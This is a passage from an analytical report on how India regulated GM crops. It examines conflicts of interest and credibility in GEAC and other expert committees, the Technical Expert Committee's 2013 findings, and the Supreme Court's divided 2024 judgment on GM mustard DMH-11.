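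IFPRI's trial studied the people who grew the brinjal rather than those who ate it, so it provides no evidence about long-term health, Ramesh's most serious reason for waiting. Bangladeshis have eaten Bt brinjal for more than a decade without an obvious outbreak of illness, but a small rise in a common disease would be almost impossible to notice. Most sellers don't label their vegetables, and 62% of the farmers in Haque and Saha's survey mixed Bt and ordinary fruit at harvest, so nobody knows who has eaten which. IFPRI also didn't look for the inserted gene in wild plants or in neighbours' saved seed.

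## Keeping expert committees credible

The 2009 committee was probably right about most of the health evidence on Bt brinjal, but many Indians did not believe it, and Ramesh set its advice aside. In a dispute like this one, expert advice helps a government only if people who dislike the advice still accept that the experts reached it properly. That seems to depend on five things:

- Competence: the members know the relevant sciences, and have the time and staff to check the evidence.
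- Independence: neither the members nor their employers gain or lose by the answer.
- Openness: outsiders can read the evidence and follow the reasoning.
- An answer to dissent: the committee replies in writing to the best objections, including those of its own members.
- Consistency: it holds every applicant to the same standard, and explains any change.

The five tests are for people who cannot check the science themselves and need some other reason to believe a committee that has. A committee can fail all five and still be right about a crop.

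### Conflicts of interest at GEAC

GEAC's small secretariat consisted of two senior officials of the environment ministry, a director and one research officer, according to *Cultivation of Genetically Modified Food Crops* (2012), the report of an inquiry by the 31 MPs on the Lok Sabha Committee on Agriculture. GEAC's co-chair, Arjula Reddy, was also running a university in Andhra Pradesh. N.K. Ganguly, a former head of the Indian Council of Medical Research, told the inquiry that he had seen 10 or 15 experts come to a meeting with huge documents they had not read and give their opinions after a few hours. He added that the MPs had never asked whether he had worked for Monsanto.

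Campaigners' main complaint was that the people judging GM crops also developed or promoted them. Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners in the Supreme Court, told the MPs that C.D. Mayee had co-chaired GEAC while sitting on the board of ISAAA, which Bhushan said Monsanto had founded and funded. Deepak Pental was developing GM mustard when he chaired the 2006 committee on Bt brinjal. Reddy was GEAC's co-chair when it accepted the report of the 2009 committee, which he had chaired.

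The most serious allegation came from P.M. Bhargava, a biologist whom the Supreme Court had nominated to attend GEAC's meetings. He said Reddy had admitted to him that laboratories had run some of the brinjal tests badly and had never run others that Bhargava had asked for. According to Bhargava, Reddy also spoke of pressure from industry, GEAC and "the Minister" to approve the crop. The MPs called this collusion and asked for an investigation. But the allegation rested on Bhargava's account of what Reddy had told him, and if "the Minister" meant the environment minister, that was Ramesh, who later stopped the crop.

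Some critics objected to any government scientist serving on the expert committees. The government replied that about 60 experts take part in the safety review, most of them from public institutes and universities outside the regulator. In the Supreme Court of India's 2024 ruling, Justice Karol pointed out that the critics' argument would disqualify a scientist merely for having a government job. He was right, but a scientist whose institute breeds GM crops has a more specific interest in the outcome than other government scientists do.

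In December 2010 GEAC adopted its own conflict-of-interest rules, which barred members from discussing an application or monitoring the trials if they had helped to develop the crop, advised its developer or worked on the same crop or trait. The rules did not cover members' families, and this soon became a problem in a case about GM rice. GEAC had allowed the University of Calcutta to run a trial if the plots were 200 metres from other rice. A member who had missed that meeting wrote to the secretary that the seed standard for this type of rice required only three metres, and in January 2011 GEAC reduced the distance to 10 metres. A newspaper then accused GEAC of favouring the member's relative. GEAC reviewed the decision in the member's absence, kept it, and extended its rules to members' spouses and children.

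GEAC was probably right about the distance, since 10 metres is more than three times the seed standard. But the member had influenced the outcome by letter, and a rule about who may speak in a meeting would not have prevented that.

### The science academies' report

After the moratorium, Ramesh asked six national academies of science, engineering, medicine and agriculture for an opinion on GM crops. They reported in 2010 that Bt brinjal had been shown "beyond reasonable doubt" to be safe to eat, and that its environmental effects were negligible. Critics accused the academies of copying parts of the text, and they had to issue a revised version. The MPs called the report a hasty "cut and paste effort".

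Ramesh needed a second opinion, and copied passages are no evidence that the academies had examined the data themselves, though their conclusion could still have been correct. If the passages came from somebody who already favoured the crop, the academies were repeating an opinion he had already heard. The academies also referred to the "overwhelming view" among their members, which implies that some disagreed. Readers would have had more reason to trust the majority if they could have seen how it answered the minority.

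Government departments mostly responded to the report in line with their responsibilities. DBT, the science department and the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR), whose institutes breed GM crops, supported it. The health research department wanted independent tests for chronic toxicity. The department for traditional medicine, which uses brinjal in some remedies, wanted public institutes to do more studies to avoid conflicts of interest. Each department may have been sincere, but a minister who could predict their responses would learn little about brinjal from them.

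### A contaminated public cotton

Public scientists hoped to develop a cheap Bt cotton whose seed farmers could save. The University of Agricultural Sciences in Dharwad took a cry1Ac gene from a national laboratory and put it into an established variety called Bikaneri Narma. GEAC approved the new cotton in May 2008 and a year later approved NHH-44 Bt, a hybrid bred from it. In the autumn of 2009, Mahyco-Monsanto told ICAR that the seed contained Monsanto's gene.

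The two genes make very similar proteins, so a test for the toxin cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, a laboratory has to examine the DNA around the gene and identify the "event", the particular place in the plant's DNA where the gene was inserted. According to ICAR, neither a national laboratory nor a private company that had analysed the cotton's DNA had detected Monsanto's event, MON 531.

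ICAR stopped production of the seed after a meeting in December 2009. The environment ministry later wrote that nobody had told GEAC. A newspaper broke the story on 30 December 2011, and ICAR did not advise the scientists to correct their 2007 paper about the cotton until a meeting that same week.

The health risk was small because MON 531 was already in approved Indian cotton, but the episode damaged the reputation of public science. ICAR's director general is a member of GEAC under the 1989 Rules, yet for two years the regulator apparently did not know that a crop it had approved was not what the developers said it was.

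GEAC had also treated this cotton leniently. In April 2008 it approved large-scale trials on 100 hectares in the north. A month later it decided that a large trial would amount to release, because farmers could save the seed, and it approved commercial growing instead. It also cited the variety's low price and popularity, which have nothing to do with safety. Bhargava, who was very critical of the brinjal tests, had himself suggested an early release as a unique case in the national interest. He had a scientific reason, since farmers were already growing cotton with the same toxin. But his view also suggests that both regulators and critics were more relaxed about a seed when no multinational company owned it.

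### The parliamentary reports of 2012 and 2017

MPs were much less dependent on the crops' success than GEAC's members were. Their inquiry, led by Basudeb Acharia, reported in 2012. It held 27 sittings, heard 50 individuals and organisations, including Monsanto and Greenpeace, and collected almost 15,000 pages of documents. The MPs wanted an Act of Parliament to establish the regulator, and more staff immediately. They also wanted to keep interested scientists out of decisions without losing their knowledge. GEAC was reviewing criticisms of its own decision on Bt brinjal, and the MPs asked the government to give that job to another body, such as the Council of Scientific and Industrial Research. They wanted field trials to stop until the system improved.

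The MPs were weaker on the science, and called themselves laymen. In one study, lambs that ate Bt cottonseed had heavier livers and testicles than other lambs, and the MPs reasonably asked experts to explain this. But they also asked about small variations in the kidneys, hearts and other organs, where the researchers had found no difference between the groups. After visiting the Vidarbha region, they accepted the claim that Bt cotton had contributed to farmers' suicides there. They checked officials' claims more thoroughly than campaigners'.

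A second committee, under Renuka Chowdhury, reported in August 2017. PRS Legislative Research's *Genetically modified crops and its impact on environment* summarises its objection that no regulator ran its own trials, which left developers room to tamper with the data. The committee also found that most of GEAC's members came from government or government-funded institutions, and that none came from the states or civil society. But it took the fact that 17 of the 20 most developed countries did not grow GM crops as evidence of danger. Countries can have other reasons not to grow them, and some of the 17, including Japan, import large quantities of GM maize and soya.

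The 2017 committee wanted a biotechnologist to head GEAC instead of a civil servant. This would give GEAC a chair who understood the data, but might make GEAC less independent, because many Indian biotechnologists develop GM crops or depend on DBT for funding.

### The Technical Expert Committee

The Technical Expert Committee (TEC) started with an advantage because both sides had asked for it. The government and the petitioners agreed on its terms of reference, according to Justice Nagarathna's opinion in the Supreme Court of India's mustard ruling. The court appointed six scientists to the committee on 10 May 2012 to advise on which safety tests GM crops needed, in what order, and when a plant could leave the greenhouse. They also had to assess the field-trial rules and India's laboratories.

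V.L. Chopra, an agricultural scientist, never served on the panel. The other five were Imran Siddiqui, a plant biologist; P.S. Ramakrishnan, an ecologist; P.S. Chauhan, a genetic toxicologist; P.C. Kesavan, a geneticist at Swaminathan's foundation; and B. Sivakumar, a former director of the National Institute of Nutrition. They were well qualified to judge toxicity and ecology, but without Chopra none of the members specialised in crop breeding or farm economics.

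The court also wanted an early answer on whether to ban open field trials. In October 2012 the five members unanimously advised a ten-year moratorium on field trials of Bt food crops. They also wanted to stop trials of HT crops until independent experts had studied the effects, including those on livelihoods, and to ban trials of GM crops in their centres of origin or diversity. Research Professional News' *Call for immediate halt to GM trials in India* (2012) reported that they also recommended moving RCGM out of DBT, because the department develops GM products.

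The government rejected the advice. In a written answer to Parliament (Lok Sabha, *Ban on Trials of GM Crops*, 2012), the environment minister, Jayanthi Natarajan, called the interim report scientifically flawed and said the panel had exceeded its mandate. The panel replied that its mandate covered anything with a bearing on field trials. The panel's argument was stronger, and in 2024 Karol agreed that the panel had largely kept to its mandate.

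On 9 November 2012 the court told the panel to consider the objections, and gave Chopra's seat to Rajendra Singh Paroda, a former head of ICAR. The National Academy of Agricultural Sciences had suggested him after objecting to the interim report, according to Down To Earth's *Why experts want GM freeze*. Paroda was also executive secretary of an association of Asian research institutes that ran a programme promoting GM technology. Aruna Rodrigues, the lead petitioner, later asked the court to ignore his findings, alleging that the government had misled the court by proposing him, according to PTI's *Activist pleads SC to ignore former ICAR DG's findings on GMO* (2013). The panel needed an agricultural scientist, but the court would have done better to ask both sides to agree on one, as they had agreed to set up the panel.

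### The final report of 2013

The final report, dated 30 June 2013, is mostly about the quality of the evidence GEAC had accepted. The members read the safety dossiers and found incomplete data, poor statistics and conclusions the results did not support. They thought several dossiers were unlikely to meet international guidelines.

They had already given an example in the interim report, from the dossier for NHH-44 Bt, the hybrid bred from the contaminated public cotton. A laboratory had reported that male and female rats weighed the same and grew at the same rate until about five months of age. Male rats normally grow much larger than females, and the members found the data "very difficult to accept". The Caravan's *Why India's Approach to Regulating GM Crops Is a Cause for Concern* (2015) concludes that the data were either invented or severely flawed, and the regulator seems not to have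 noticed.

Five members signed the report, and their main recommendations were:

- No more field trials until the government had fixed the gaps in regulation, with no time limit in place of the earlier ten years.
- Feeding studies over a rodent's lifetime and over several generations.
- No release of GM crops for which India is a centre of origin or diversity.
- A complete ban on HT crops, which they spelled out in a correction dated 12 July.
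- A full-time secretariat of scientists, set up with help from Norway, whose regulators also weigh social and economic effects.
- Regulators in the environment and health ministries, with members free of conflicts of interest.
- Trials only at certified sites, and never on leased land, which somebody might later use for another purpose.

The case for more staff, better sites and longer feeding studies was strong. The case for banning HT crops was weaker, because it rested partly on the loss of weeding jobs and the small size of Indian farms, and nobody on the panel was an economist. The members also wrote that no population ate large amounts of a Bt crop directly as a major food, but South Africans had been eating Bt white maize, a staple there, for about a decade.

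Stopping trials also conflicted with their finding that a greenhouse cannot reproduce field conditions, because a halt would cut off evidence about yields and ecology that only field trials can provide. They exempted research trials from the moratorium on Bt food crops, but elsewhere advised against any more field trials until the government had closed the gaps.

### What Paroda filed

Paroda did not sign the other members' report. According to Down To Earth's *Indefinite ban on GM field trials recommended*, he missed the last meeting, in Chennai, and attached no dissent. The Caravan repeated in 2015 that he had not written one. But the 2024 judgment shows that he had sent the court a separate report, which Karol quotes at length and calls a dissent, while Nagarathna calls it a "separate note". The government had also told Parliament in 2014 that there were two final reports. Down To Earth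 may still have been right that Paroda did not attach his objections to the other members' report.

He accused his colleagues of taking an ideological position against GM crops and multinational companies, and of going on a "fault finding mission". He said they had refused to discuss the objections to the interim report, despite the court's order, and had relied on scientists whose claims other regulators had examined and rejected. He had seen only 26 pages of their draft. The others replied to the agriculture ministry in an annex, so they had not ignored every objection. It is hard to tell from outside whether they discussed the rest properly, because the two accounts conflict.

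The two reports differ less on policy than the dispute suggests. Paroda also wanted a permanent team to assess risks, new guidelines, better public laboratories and official trial sites instead of leased land. But he thought the existing safety rules for trials were adequate, so trials could continue while the government made these improvements, and he did not oppose HT crops.

The government filed its objections in April 2014. That November, Environment Minister Prakash Javadekar told Parliament that neither the government nor the court had banned field trials (Lok Sabha, *Committee on GM Crops*, 2014). The court had not accepted the panel's advice to stop them.

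| Body | Competence | Independence | Openness | Answer to dissent | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEAC | Part-time experts, few staff | Weak: some members had ties to developers | Minutes online; safety data only after legal pressure | By Bhargava's account, poor | Skipped a trial stage for the public cotton |
| 2009 brinjal committee | Good on health, weaker on ecology | Weak: GEAC's co-chair led it | Good: public report | Good: detailed replies | Dropped the 2006 request for a comparison with other methods |
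| Science academies | Good on paper | Doubtful: copied text | Public, then revised | Minority's reasons unclear | Only one opinion to judge by |
| Parliamentary committees | Weak on science | Good | Good: named witnesses | Mixed: quoted officials at length, often dismissed them | Easier on critics than on officials |
| TEC | Good on toxicity, no economist | Good until the dispute over Paroda | Good: public within weeks | Replied to the ministry; Paroda's objections in a separate report | Ten-year halt became indefinite |

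### Did activists or officials cause the distrust?

Ronald Herring argues that activists politicised sound science. On this view, the committees lost credibility because their answers were unwelcome, and better procedures would not have helped them much. Aniket Aga instead blames closed decision-making, missing safety data and unclear responsibility. In *The million-dollar question*, a review of Aga's book in The Wire Science, Shambhavi Naik adds that the state funds and regulates biotechnology, develops products and sometimes buys them.

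Herring can point out that disclosure did not calm the dispute. GEAC put the brinjal dossier online and the 2009 committee answered its critics in detail, but the opposition grew. Outsiders also kept finding real faults, which supports Aga. A company detected the contamination in the public cotton, and a court's panel noticed the implausible rat data. Both explanations could be true, since a campaign is more effective when the officials it attacks have made mistakes.

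A blind review could separate the two. Foreign regulators would review dossiers from several countries without knowing where each came from. If India's did as well as the rest, Herring's case would be much stronger. The review would also settle a disagreement between Pental and the TEC. Pental told The Caravan that India's standards are as strict as those of rich countries, though he conceded that people may not always follow them, while the TEC thought several dossiers would fail abroad.

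A survey could test where the distrust comes from by showing people the same safety finding and varying who had reached it, for example a committee that included the crop's developers or one with no ties to them. If the independent committee persuaded many more people, Aga would be right that the state's conduct matters. If people rejected the finding equally in both cases, the distrust would have to have another source, such as campaigns or a dislike of Monsanto.

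For now, Aga seems more convincing on why the committees lost trust, and Herring on why reform might not end the dispute, because better procedures would not address Vandana Shiva's objection about who owns the seed.

### Single regulator, disclosure and published dissent

The government wanted one regulator to replace the chain of committees. PRS Legislative Research's *Are genetically modified crops safe enough* noted that the Cabinet had approved a Biotechnology Regulatory Authority of India Bill by 2010 and that the government had listed it for several sessions of Parliament without introducing it. The government introduced the bill in 2013. Greenpeace protested by making a crop circle near Delhi, and the bill lapsed when the Lok Sabha's term ended in 2014.

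A permanent authority with its own staff would have been more competent than a committee of busy people meeting for a few hours. But the 2010 plan would have put it under DBT, moving the final decision from the environment ministry to the department that promotes the crops. The TEC's proposal to use the environment and health ministries avoids this, though Herring would expect those ministries to be too cautious. An authority that answered to Parliament, with a budget independent of these ministries, would be easier for both sides to accept.

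The next attempt was narrower. In its July 2024 ruling the Supreme Court told the government to verify experts' records and make them declare conflicts of interest. On 31 December 2024 the environment ministry published draft amendments to the 1989 Rules and gave the public 60 days to comment. Under the draft, experts would have to declare any conflict in writing when they joined a committee, and update the declaration when circumstances changed. They would stay out of discussions in which they had a direct or indirect interest, and the committee's chair would settle doubtful cases, according to PTI's *Govt moves to tighten rules for transparency in GM crop panel decisions*.

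The draft let a committee ask a member for professional advice on an application in which that member had a conflict of interest. Down To Earth's *Objections raised over Centre's proposed changes to verify conflict of interest* reported a broader objection from the Coalition for a GM-Free India. The coalition argued that a scientist with their own GM crop gains whenever the committee accepts weak tests for someone else's, because they can then ask for the same treatment. Leaving the room for one item does not remove that interest, so the coalition wanted to keep developers and their close relatives off the committees altogether. It also complained that the draft left members to police themselves.

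GEAC's own 2010 rules were stricter in one respect, since they expressly excluded members working on the same crop or trait. The draft's advantage was that it would have the force of law, but it is unclear whether the ministry ever finalized it.

The coalition is right that disclosure and recusal are not enough, but excluding developers would deprive GEAC of many of the people who know most about the crops. Developers could instead give evidence, as they did to the MPs in 2010 and 2011, and answer questions on the record while others decide. GEAC could also borrow reviewers from foreign regulators, which would be expensive but would make it less dependent on a small group of Indian specialists.

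An easier reform would be for a committee to publish its majority and minority reports as one document, with each side's reply to the other. Had the TEC done this in 2013, readers would have seen that all six scientists thought the system needed major improvements but disagreed over whether to stop trials in the meantime. Some members might be less frank if their names appeared beside an unpopular view, so the document could give the arguments and the vote count without showing how each member voted.

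## Defending an approval in court: GM mustard

DMH-11 came before GEAC while the committee was still being criticized over brinjal. A public university had developed the mustard, so the fear that a foreign company would own the seed was a weaker objection than it had been to Mahyco's crops. Opponents concentrated on the plant's tolerance of a weedkiller and on how GEAC had handled the application. In July 2024, two Supreme Court judges reviewing the same record disagreed on whether the approval was valid.

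### How three genes make hybrid seed

Plants from a cross between two different lines often yield more than either parent, but mustard mostly fertilises itself. Breeders can prevent this on a research plot by removing the male parts of the flowers by hand, but not on the scale that farmers need. They therefore want a female line that makes no pollen.

The Delhi team gave one parent line barnase, a gene from a soil bacterium that makes an enzyme that destroys RNA, which cells need to make proteins. They joined the gene to a switch that turns on only in the tissue that feeds young pollen. That tissue dies, so the plant makes no pollen, but the rest of the plant grows normally. Any seed it sets must come from another line's pollen. The hybrid could inherit the same sterility and give farmers a poor harvest, so the team put a second gene, barstar, into the other parent. Barstar makes a protein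 that attaches to the barnase enzyme and disables it.

The bar gene helps seed producers maintain the female line. A plant without pollen can't fertilise itself, so the producer crosses it with the ordinary version of the same variety, and only half of the seedlings inherit barnase. The other half make pollen and would lead to non-hybrid seed in the seed field, but they look the same as the sterile half until they flower. The team placed bar next to barnase, so a seedling gets both genes or neither, and a spray of glufosinate kills the seedlings without them.

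The male line carries bar too. Every DMH-11 plant in a farmer's field therefore has at least one copy and can survive glufosinate.

### Whether DMH-11 is a herbicide-tolerant crop

The government told the Supreme Court that it had approved a way of making hybrids, not an HT crop. The distinction mattered because the TEC had advised a ban on all HT crops. Prashant Bhushan, for the petitioners, called this argument "completely illogical", according to LiveLaw. The petitioners argued that the bar gene is strongly active in the parent lines and in the hybrid, The Leaflet reported.

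The two sides mostly agree about the biology but define an HT crop differently. DMH-11 is one if the term covers any plant that survives a weedkiller, but not if it covers only plants sold so that farmers can spray over them, as long as farmers obey GEAC's ban on spraying. Cotton growers have planted illegal HT seed over a large area to save on weeding, so it would be rash to assume that mustard growers will obey the ban.

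*More than weeds* (Prasanna, Kishnan and Ravikanth, 2026) argues that HT mustard doesn't suit India's small farms, where families grow several crops together. It expects the crop to harm pollinators and wild plants that people eat, and to make farmers more dependent on costly chemicals. This assumes that farmers will spray herbicide. Spraying would kill chickpeas grown between rows of mustard, which gives farmers who mix the two a good reason not to do it. The damage therefore depends on how many farmers would give up mixed cropping.

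In October 2022, the month India approved DMH-11, Australia's gene technology regulator licensed the chemical company BASF to release a GM mustard commercially. According to *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026), the regulator judged the risk to people and the environment negligible. BASF's plant is not DMH-11, but its licence lists two similar traits, restored fertility and herbicide tolerance. The licence supports the Indian government's case on safety, but because it lists herbicide tolerance as a trait, it weakens the government's claim that the tolerance is only a tool for seed producers.

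GEAC could have avoided this argument by assessing the crop both for farmers who obey the ban and for farmers who spray. If the crop had passed both assessments, the label would have mattered much less.

### What the yield trials compared

In trials over three seasons, DMH-11 averaged about 2,670 kilograms a hectare. By the government's figures, this was 28% more than Varuna, the national benchmark, and 37% more than the regional benchmarks. Critics objected that Varuna dates from the 1970s and is not a hybrid. Seed companies and the Delhi team itself had already bred mustard hybrids without inserting genes. The government replied that it had never claimed DMH-11 yielded more than these hybrids.

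Both sides were right, because they were answering different questions. The trials compared DMH-11 with Varuna, one of its parents, so they measured the gain from crossing. None of the three inserted genes raises yield by itself. Testing whether farmers need a GM hybrid means growing it beside the best non-GM hybrid on sale. If that hybrid yielded 20% more than Varuna (an invented figure), DMH-11, which yielded 28% more than Varuna, would yield about 7% more than the hybrid (1.28 ÷ 1.20).

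Supporters can answer that DMH-11 is only the first product of the method. Breeders have other ways to make mustard sterile, but these work with fewer parent lines, so barnase and barstar should let breeders try many more crosses. Business Standard reported that the 2022 approval covered the parent lines so that breeders could develop new hybrids from them, and a commentary from IFPRI urged the government to allow the crop partly for this reason. This hope is reasonable, but trials of DMH-11 can't test it. In a better trial, breeders would make hybrids from the same parents with and without the inserted genes and compare how many good ones each method produces.

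### From the safety report to the approval

The Supreme Court of India's 2024 ruling gives most of the dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2016 | GEAC appoints a sub-committee to look into questions about DMH-11 |
| 5 September 2016 | The ministry posts the sub-committee's safety report for 30 days of public comment |
| 11 May 2017 | GEAC recommends environmental release |
| October 2017 | A ministry document shows that the application is on hold |
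| 21 March 2018 | GEAC reconsiders and asks for field demonstrations |
| 20 September 2018 | GEAC approves plans for studies of honeybees and other pollinators |
| 25 August 2022 | GEAC appoints a committee to advise whether it still needs those studies |
| 18 October 2022 | GEAC recommends release without them |
| 25 October 2022 | The ministry tells the university |
| 3 November 2022 | The Supreme Court tells the government not to allow planting |

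The safety report drew more than 700 comments, according to Millennium Post's *House panel may review clearance for GM mustard's commercial cultivation*. The 2017 recommendation went to the environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, for final approval, which never came. No court order required the ministry to wait. Das reported that it had kept the matter pending after "various representations from different stakeholders".

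GEAC wanted the pollinator studies because bees feed heavily on mustard flowers and carry the pollen between fields. The studies were to take place on up to five acres each at an agricultural university in Ludhiana and a research institute in Delhi. GEAC put them off between 2018 and 2021, and the university then asked to be excused. The 2022 committee agreed that the studies were unnecessary. It concluded from Canadian and Australian data that the barnase and barstar proteins were not new to honeybees and that the bees treated GM and ordinary canola alike.

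The approval was valid for four years and came with conditions. A monitoring committee with two outside experts would visit the growing sites. The university had to supply GEAC with detailed testing procedures, and seed packets had to list the inserted genes in English, Hindi and the local language. Nobody could use herbicide on the crop in farmers' fields. Commercial sale would also have to comply with the Seeds Act, 1966. S&P Global described the release as a stage of seed production and testing before any commercial clearance.

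Mishra and colleagues reported that the court's halt came with only 10 to 15 days of the best planting time left. The order was meant to last a week, until the next hearing on 10 November. Some trial plots had apparently already been planted, since Down To Earth's *Three-day hearing concluded by new bench* reports that field trials began soon after the approval.

### Two decades of interim orders

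The petitions that stopped the mustard had been before the court since 2004 and 2005. In September 2006 the judges told GEAC to withhold all approvals, but on 13 October they made an exception for the mustard and let its developers plant DMH-11 for experiments in named fields.

Over the next two years the court relied mostly on promises from the government. In December 2006 it considered a recommendation under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, against field-testing certain genetic technologies without adequate data. It told GEAC to consider the effects of the trials but did not stop them. In February 2007 the government promised the results of field tests within six weeks, and that August it promised to put the allergy and toxicity tests for Bt cotton online. In April 2008 the petitioners asked for isolation distances that varied by crop and a testing standard of 0.01%.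 The judges passed both requests to GEAC. In August they ordered the government to prove that it had complied. The petitioners filed contempt cases in 2007 and 2016, alleging that officials had broken the court's orders.

Indian lawyers call this method a continuing mandamus. The court keeps a case open and issues one order after another instead of ruling once. This lets judges correct an agency gradually, without having to understand a whole technology at the start. But for 20 years the court did not rule on the main question, whether the 1989 Rules were constitutional. Justice Karol was impatient with this when he heard the case in January 2024. According to LiveLaw, he told the lawyers that the court did not want "any ad hoc-ism" in a matter pending since 2004.

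A third petition, in 2016, challenged the 30-day consultation on the mustard and asked for proper guidelines on how GEAC should judge a release. That October, the government promised the court that it would not release anything before 17 October, while experts considered the comments. In November 2017, the government said it had not decided.

The 2022 order was still in force when Justice Dinesh Maheshwari, who led the bench, retired in May 2023. In November a new bench ran out of time and postponed the case, according to Telangana Today's *SC adjourns till Jan hearing on pleas challenging release of GM mustard* (2023). Hearings resumed in January 2024 before Justices Nagarathna and Karol, who ruled on 23 July. By then the halt, which was meant to last a week, had lasted 20 months.

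### Two standards of review

Both judges held that courts may review GEAC's decisions, and both said they were reviewing GEAC's decision-making process, not the science. They disagreed about how much the law requires of that process.

Karol asked whether GEAC had stayed within the law and made a well-informed decision. He took this test from a dam safety case in which the court had declined to choose between experts who disagreed. He also held that courts should presume a government policy serves the public interest unless an opponent shows that it is manifestly arbitrary or similarly defective. He quoted a warning to courts, from a ruling on iodised salt, not to "rush in where even scientists and medical experts are careful to tread". Another case he quoted gives the government a right to "trial and error" if it acts in good faith. The comparison is weak because that case was about economic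 policy, which a government can usually reverse, and a gene that has spread into other mustard is much harder to recall.

Nagarathna started from the constitutional right to a safe and healthy environment. In her view, the precautionary principle requires the state to assess a risk before it acts, so a missing study can make an approval unlawful. She also held that people affected by a decision must have a real part in it, and that good officials and technical expertise are not enough. According to *(GM) Mustard and More*, an analysis on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, she stressed that she was examining only whether the approval process had been proper.

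Karol saw GEAC's decision to drop the pollinator studies as an expert judgement about evidence, while Nagarathna saw it as a failure to meet a legal duty. Karol's approach protects the public from judges' scientific mistakes. Nagarathna made at least one when she wrote that for billions of years organisms had exchanged DNA only with their own kind, but *Agrobacterium* moves DNA into plants in nature.

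Karol's approach has the opposite weakness, because it relies on written rules that regulators may not follow. He read the government's 2016 guidelines on risk assessment alongside the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on GM organisms, and concluded that India's framework was sufficient and robust. The guidelines require a risk assessor to look for evidence beyond the application, but the TEC had found that GEAC accepted poor data from developers, including the implausible rat weights. Karol answered that gaps in the system did not automatically violate anyone's fundamental rights.

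### Where the judges disagreed

Nagarathna's best point was that GEAC never explained why it changed its mind. In 2018 it wanted pollinator studies, and in 2022 it approved the crop without them. New foreign evidence can't easily explain the change, because Canadian farmers had been growing canola with barnase and barstar since the 1990s. Karol replied that GEAC had appointed a committee on this point and considered other documents as well. The petitioners had also argued that GEAC unlawfully handed its decision to that committee, citing a ruling that an environmental tribunal can't leave its core work to experts. Karol rejected this because the tribunal acts as a court and GEAC does not, and because the committee had only a limited question to answer. He was right about delegation, but that doesn't settle whether GEAC owed the public an explanation.

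Karol also relied on comments that the government had obtained from DBT and the department of agricultural research in the summer of 2022. He listed the two departments' duties to show that they were suitable advisers, but they were also the departments most likely to approve. DBT's duties include promoting the "large scale use of Biotechnology", and the department of agricultural research oversees ICAR, whose institutes breed GM crops. The comments did not include any from the health ministry.

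Nagarathna also noticed this gap. Nobody from the Indian Council of Medical Research or the health ministry attended the meeting of 18 October 2022. Their absence from one meeting would prove little if health experts had already examined the crop, but the Coalition for a GM-Free India claimed that no independent health expert had ever taken part. The ministry denied breaking any rules and pointed to its 2016 consultation, Business Standard reported, but public comment, though useful, does not replace having a toxicologist on the committee.

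She also objected that nobody had fed the crop to animals over the long term or across generations. Mustard oil contains almost no protein, so people who eat only the oil would hardly be exposed to the new proteins. But many Indians also eat the leaves as a vegetable and the seeds as a spice, and cattle eat the cake left after pressing. A feeding study of leaves and seed would therefore have been a fair request, and a laboratory could have done it before any release.

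Her objection to foreign research was too broad. The 2022 committee relied entirely on foreign studies, and she held that conclusions about safety and ecology cannot be carried over to India. But a protein is digested the same way in India as in Canada. Her objection is stronger on ecology, because India has native honeybee species that Canada and Australia lack, and its farms are much smaller. GEAC should have said which foreign findings applied in India and which it needed to check.

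The ban on herbicide use was the weakest part of the approval. Nagarathna pointed out that it came with no means of checking what farmers sprayed, and India's experience with Bt cotton refuges supports her point. Karol relied on the other safeguards, such as the duty to report harm and GEAC's power to revoke the approval. Two outside experts could inspect a few seed plots, but they could not monitor spraying across India's roughly nine million hectares of mustard.

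Nagarathna thought the central government should have consulted the mustard-growing states, while Karol considered the central government the main authority on GM experiments. The existing arrangement made little sense under either view. The second round of trials in 2014 needed the states' consent, so a state could block a small trial plot, but states had no say in the release of the same crop in 2022.

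Nagarathna also thought it beyond doubt that India is a centre of origin and diversity for mustard. She was too confident, because botanists still argue about where the crop arose. Even if it arose elsewhere, local varieties could be worth protecting. The Attorney General had told the court that India's mustard gene pool was narrow, but that might be a reason to protect what is left.

Karol argued mainly that only open fields can show how a plant performs and affects its surroundings. He therefore saw field trials as part of precaution and thought they should continue. This argument works if the 2022 release was a test, as he and S&P Global described it. It works less well if the release was the start of commercial growing, and the conditions about farmers' fields and seed labels suggest that GEAC was already planning for that. Both judges wanted more field data. Karol was content to collect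 it after the release, but Nagarathna wanted some of it beforehand and complained that GEAC had approved the release before anyone did the field studies on bees.

### What follows if either judge prevails

If a larger bench agrees with Nagarathna, the approval would be struck down and the university would have to go back to GEAC. She held that both Indian and international law oblige GEAC to order the long-term and multi-generation studies that the TEC had recommended. GEAC would also have to decide whether DMH-11 is an HT crop, use Indian research, and consult the states and other ministries. The same reasoning would apply to other GM food crops, including Bt brinjal. Public developers would find the extra cost hardest to bear. SpicyIP reported that by 2017 the Delhi team had spent 14 years and 700 million rupees on its mustard. The team had no sales revenue to fund further work.

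If the bench agrees with Karol, the release can go ahead and courts will seldom overturn GEAC's decisions in future, because opponents would have to prove a serious legal fault rather than a gap in the evidence. But the approval was for four years, so it expired in October 2026 unless GEAC has renewed it or the court decides that the time under the halt doesn't count. GEAC was supposed to base any renewal on a report of the university's compliance with the conditions, but there can be little to report because nobody was allowed to plant the crop.

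The bench could also take a middle course by ordering GEAC to explain its decision, settle the question of herbicide tolerance and obtain the bee studies, while letting the university plant isolated test plots. This would answer Nagarathna's best objections without making the judges decide which scientists are right.

### The promised policy and the stalled case

The two judges agreed on several directions:

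- The environment ministry must hold a national consultation, preferably within four months, and draw up a policy on research, cultivation and trade in GM crops with the states, farmers and experts.
- The government must vet its experts and make them declare conflicts of interest, preferably under rules with legal force.
- Imported GM food, and edible oil in particular, must comply with the labelling section of the food safety law.

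SpicyIP also reports a direction to rebuild GEAC as an independent body that includes experts in ethics and sociology. This direction was probably Nagarathna's alone, since the official summary does not list it among the joint directions and only she cites the case on which the direction relies.

Three weeks after the ruling, a group that included campaigners asked the ministry's top civil servant to begin the consultation, according to Down To Earth's *Stakeholders urge MoEFCC to begin consultations on devising GM crops policy*. The four months ended in November 2024. In December the ministry published its draft rules on conflicts of interest. At some point the government appointed a committee of agricultural and climate scientists to draft the policy, according to a news report reposted in Genetic Literacy Project's *With only insect resistant Bt cotton approved, India set to address fate*.

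A written policy may change less than the judges hoped. According to an article in Deccan Herald, in 2004 the government adopted a policy on farm biotechnology from a task force under M.S. Swaminathan, but regulators have not used it to guide their decisions.

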